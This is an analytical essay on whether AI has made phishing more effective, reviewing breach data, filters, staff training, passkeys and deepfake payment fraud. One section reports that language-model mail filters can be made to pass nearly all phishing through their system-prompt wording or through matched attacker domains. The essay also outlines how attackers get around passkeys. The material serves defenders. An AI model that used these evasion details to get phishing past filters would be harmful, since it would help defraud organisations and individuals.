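Skeptics can point out that three years after ChatGPT appeared, breaches still began with phishing about as often as before. Verizon summarizes its advice to defenders as "Refinement, not revolution". On this view, attackers already had plenty of adequate lures, so cheaper and better-written ones didn't help them much.

The main reply is that the data are too old. Verizon's incident data end on October 31, 2025, a month before Hoxhunt's jump began and more than three months before EvilTokens launched. The full report warned that its assessment of AI might be obsolete by publication. Attacks could also have grown stronger without changing outcomes if defenses improved at the same time.

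None of these statistics can isolate AI's effect, because none compares AI-written and human-written lures sent to similar targets. Investigators record how an attacker got in and how much the victim lost, but seldom who or what wrote the email. A change in the totals could equally come from a new login trick, one very active gang or a change in how incidents are reported.

The skeptics have the better case for organizations up to late 2025, since a large effect on phishing should have shown up in at least one of the two sets of breach data. Their case is weaker for fraud against individuals, because AI-linked losses in the FBI's data were about 20 times higher for investment scams than for business email compromise. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. EvilTokens spread quickly, but the number of phishing sites remained below its 2025 peak. Verizon's next report should cover November 2025 to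 October 2026. If about 16% of breaches in that period still start with phishing, it will be much harder to argue that the effect is just delayed.

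## Which defenses fail, and which do not depend on spotting the lure?

The fourth premise is that the defenses fail to stop the extra attacks. Spam filters and staff training work only if the filter or the employee recognizes a deceptive message, so better lures weaken them. Other defenses, such as a login key that doesn't work on fake sites, protect even a reader who believes the message.

### What a filter can check

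A mail filter checks where an email came from before it considers the wording. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which shows that the domain's owner vouches for the message and that nobody altered it on the way. DMARC compares these results with the address the reader sees and specifies what the receiving server should do if they don't match.

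SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify which domain sent a message, not whether the sender is honest. The attacker who targets the accounts clerk can't easily send mail from the supplier's domain, but he can register one that differs by a letter and set up all three checks so that his messages pass. If he has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, messages he sends from it pass without that setup.

Filters therefore also judge a sender's reputation. They block domains that send too much mail, so attackers have to keep buying new ones, which Heiding and colleagues estimate costs about one cent per email. That cost would make the spam campaign Herley described unprofitable, since it earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, but it hardly matters to a spear-phisher who expects to earn $1.72 per email.

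Czybik and colleagues report that the commercial filter at TU Braunschweig flagged only 1 of 3,949 AI-written phishing emails. They had exempted their server from filtering during the trial itself, so their click rates apply only if every email gets past the filter. This result suggests that nearly all would.

They also point out that their own attack reused a limited set of fake senders, so defenders who noticed the campaign could have blocked the remaining emails by sender name. A model can write a different email to every employee, but the emails may still share a sender, a domain or a link. Attackers can vary those too, at some extra cost.

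### Language models as filters

Rewording alone can weaken older filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites tests in which Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint were substantially less accurate on phishing emails that a language model had rephrased.

Defenders can also have a language model read incoming mail. Heiding's team asked models to score how suspicious an email was from 0 to 100 and counted 50 or more as a detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails, including every one written by an AI or a human expert. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI emails that the team had sent to real people, so detection depends heavily on the model.

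Claude marked no legitimate emails as phishing, but the test included only 18 of them, so its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 15%. Claude also often cited the sender's details as its reason for suspicion, and those details would look normal in an email from a colleague's hijacked account.

False alarms matter because most email is legitimate. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing. A filter that catches 97% of the phishing and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will catch 97 phishing emails and raise about 1,000 false alarms. More than nine in ten of its warnings will be wrong, and employees may learn to ignore them.

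Screening that mail would cost $300 to $900 at the prices Heiding's team paid. By the team's middle estimates, the 97 emails would have earned the attacker only about $167. The researchers think most models already prevent more loss than they cost, but that depends on how much phishing a company receives and how much it could lose. They are probably right for businesses, since the average business email compromise complaint to the FBI in 2024 involved about $129,000.

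A larger test shows that such filters can fail when their instructions change. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, had 11 models judge 2,000 synthetic emails under ten sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, but 97% when they stressed efficiency.

Models did best when instructed to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's. They caught up to 93.7% of phishing emails with a false-positive rate of 3.8%, which in the 100,000-email example means about 3,800 false alarms for 94 catches. This overstates how well the check would work in practice, because the domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate test emails, whereas real companies often link to other sites.

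An attacker can also defeat the check by registering one domain and using it for both the sender and the link. This reduced detection by up to half. The models followed their instructions correctly, but the instructions were based on the assumption that matching domains meant the email was safe. Litvak concludes that models need outside information such as the domain's age, since a newly registered domain is suspicious however good the email is.

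Detectors trained specifically on AI-written phishing can score even higher. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites one that identified 98.96% of it. But if such a detector works by recognizing the style of AI text, it will also flag legitimate emails that employees write with AI.

### Does training help?

Employees have to catch whatever the filter misses. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The employees received simulated phishing emails over eight months. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

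The trained groups had a failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of lure mattered far more, since the weakest lure drew clicks from 1–2% of recipients and the strongest from about 30%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. How recently they had taken the annual security course made no significant difference.

Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. Those who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later, perhaps because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a static page did no better. But finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, so it may have selected for careful people more than scrolling down a page did.

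Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. Employees took a lecture course, a course with exercises or no course, and then received one simulated phishing email. Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained ones 9.8%. The title is stronger than the evidence, because only 462 people were untrained. That makes the difference uncertain by almost three percentage points in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

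The study also found weak evidence that training helps more against convincing lures. The effect of training was about nine points more favorable on the hardest emails than on the easiest. That would matter for AI spear-phishing, but the result relies on fewer than 200 untrained people who got a hard email, and the authors treat it cautiously.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months. They found that training employees after they clicked on a phishing email did not make them more resilient, and could even make them more susceptible.

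Training vendors reply that these trials tested bad training. Hoxhunt agrees that annual courses and pop-up lessons do little. It recommends that everyone do 30-second interactive exercises at least once a month, with rewards for reporting and difficulty that adapts to each person. At the energy company AES, switching to this approach coincided with a drop in the failure rate from 7.6% to 1.6%. Hoxhunt concedes that its cases are not randomized trials.

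KnowBe4, another vendor, has far more data. In *Data Confirms Value of Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing*, Grimes and Kraemer analyze records of 32 million users. Those who got simulated phishing emails at least weekly failed 1.79% of them, compared with 10.69% for those tested less than once a quarter. The weekly group was better at the start, with 9% failing their first test compared with 14% of the other group. But the weekly group's failure rate then fell by more than three-quarters, while the other group's fell by less than a fifth, so the initial difference explains only part of the gap.

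But the weekly group may have learned to recognize KnowBe4's emails rather than phishing in general. Failure rates depend heavily on which email users get. By the company's own figures, users failed 7.1% of tests when software picked the template and 2.7% when administrators picked it or it was picked at random.

More records of this kind won't settle the dispute. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees, who saw a lesson whenever they clicked on a simulated phishing email. Those who clicked on one clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Much of that gap came from lasting differences between people, which anyone reading the raw logs can easily mistake for an effect of the training.

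A better test would randomly assign employees to frequent adaptive practice or to none, then send both groups the same unfamiliar lures. Someone other than the vendor would write the lures, and some would be AI-personalized. If the practiced group clicked far less often, and still did months later, the vendors would be right.

If 200 employees each receive one lure, and each has a 1.79% chance of clicking, which is their best figure, there is a 97% chance that at least one will click. Training can reduce the number of incidents, but an organization that one click can ruin also needs defenses that don't depend on employees spotting the lure.

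Reporting is more promising because it needs only one alert reader. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that 16.81% of more than 50,000 Walmart employees reported a test email and 7.22% clicked. If ten people receive the same lure and act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 84%, and the chance that at least one clicks is 53%. The security team then has to delete the other copies in time. At Rozema and Davis' company, half of the reports came within 21 minutes, but the first report came before the first click for only about half of the lures. Personalized emails make this harder because the team has to work out which other messages belong to the attack.

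### Why a passkey defeats a fake login page

A passkey takes the reader's judgment out of the login. It replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys:

1. When the clerk sets up a passkey, her phone or laptop creates two keys for that site's domain. The site gets the public key, and the private key stays on her device or in her password manager.
2. At each login, the site sends a random number. Her device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public one.
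3. Her browser uses the passkey only on the domain she created it for, and it includes the address of the current page in what the device signs.

Suppose an employee signs in with a passkey, and a perfect lure takes her to a perfect copy of her employer's login page. The copy is at a different address, so the browser finds no passkey to use there, and she has no password to type. Even if the attacker obtained a signature through the fake page, the real site would reject it because it would contain the wrong address. A six-digit code from an app offers much less protection, because she can type it into the fake page and the attacker's software can pass it to the real site within seconds.

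Google began requiring physical security keys, which use the same principle, in early 2017. In 2018 it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. In 2022, attackers texted employees of the internet company Cloudflare a link to a fake login page, and three of them entered their passwords. Cloudflare said the attackers still couldn't get in, because every login also required a physical security key.

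The same attackers were far more successful elsewhere, with Rozema and Davis citing a count of 9,931 compromised accounts at more than 130 organizations. Neither company ran a controlled experiment, but at Cloudflare the lure fooled people and the theft still failed, as expected from the design.

### How attackers get around passkeys

Many sites keep a password or a texted code as a fallback for people who lose their devices. An attacker can use a fake page to tell people that their passkey isn't working and ask for the password or code instead, so passkeys give full protection only if the organization turns the fallback off.

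When an employee loses her phone, the help desk must restore her access, and an attacker can call and pretend to be her. Attackers reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts this way in 2023, which cost the company an estimated $100 million. A strict identity check before any reset would block this attack but also slow down honest employees.

Device-code phishing, the method EvilTokens sells, doesn't use a fake page. The victim enters the attacker's code on Microsoft's real site, so the attacker gets in even though the passkey works as designed. Organizations can block this type of login for staff who don't need it. Malware on an infected computer can also bypass the passkey by stealing the session cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in, after the user has logged in.

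Passkeys stop the most common form of login theft but don't end account takeovers. Attackers can still deceive people with a help-desk call or an approval code, and AI could make that easier too. Organizations therefore have good reason to limit the damage someone can do with any one account. Czybik and colleagues recommend giving employees access only to what they need and dividing the network so that an intruder can't move freely through it.

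### When the victim sends the money

None of this helps if the attacker doesn't need a login. In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. It asked for a secret transaction, and according to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were all fakes, which police believed the fraudsters had made from publicly available footage.

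The call overcame the employee's doubts, and the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million), discovering the fraud only after checking with head office. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said its internal systems had not been compromised.

The employee had spotted the lure, and better training in spotting lures might have changed little, because the video call supplied the evidence a careful person would look for. A passkey would have made no difference either. A call to the chief financial officer before the first transfer, on a number from the company directory rather than the message, would have stopped the fraud. The same check eventually exposed it. Requiring a second person to independently approve large payments would have added another chance to catch it.

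Confirming payments by phone also holds up well against large numbers of lures. A filter has to check every email, but a company needs to confirm only unusual payments and changes to bank details, however many fake invoices arrive. The weakness is that employees may skip the call, and fraudsters demand secrecy and speed to get them to do so.

Frauds like Arup's still seem to be rare, or at least rarely recognized. The FBI recorded about $30 million in losses from AI-linked business email compromise for 2025, and a single case the size of Arup's would have made up most of that. The total can also include losses from AI-written emails, so the amount lost to cloned voices and faces may be even smaller.

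Individuals are harder to protect. A parent who gets a desperate call in a child's voice can hang up and dial the child's usual number. But someone who has spent two months talking to a fake investment adviser has no real adviser to call, so they log in to the bank and send the money willingly. By then, only the bank or a friend who hears about it can stop the payment.
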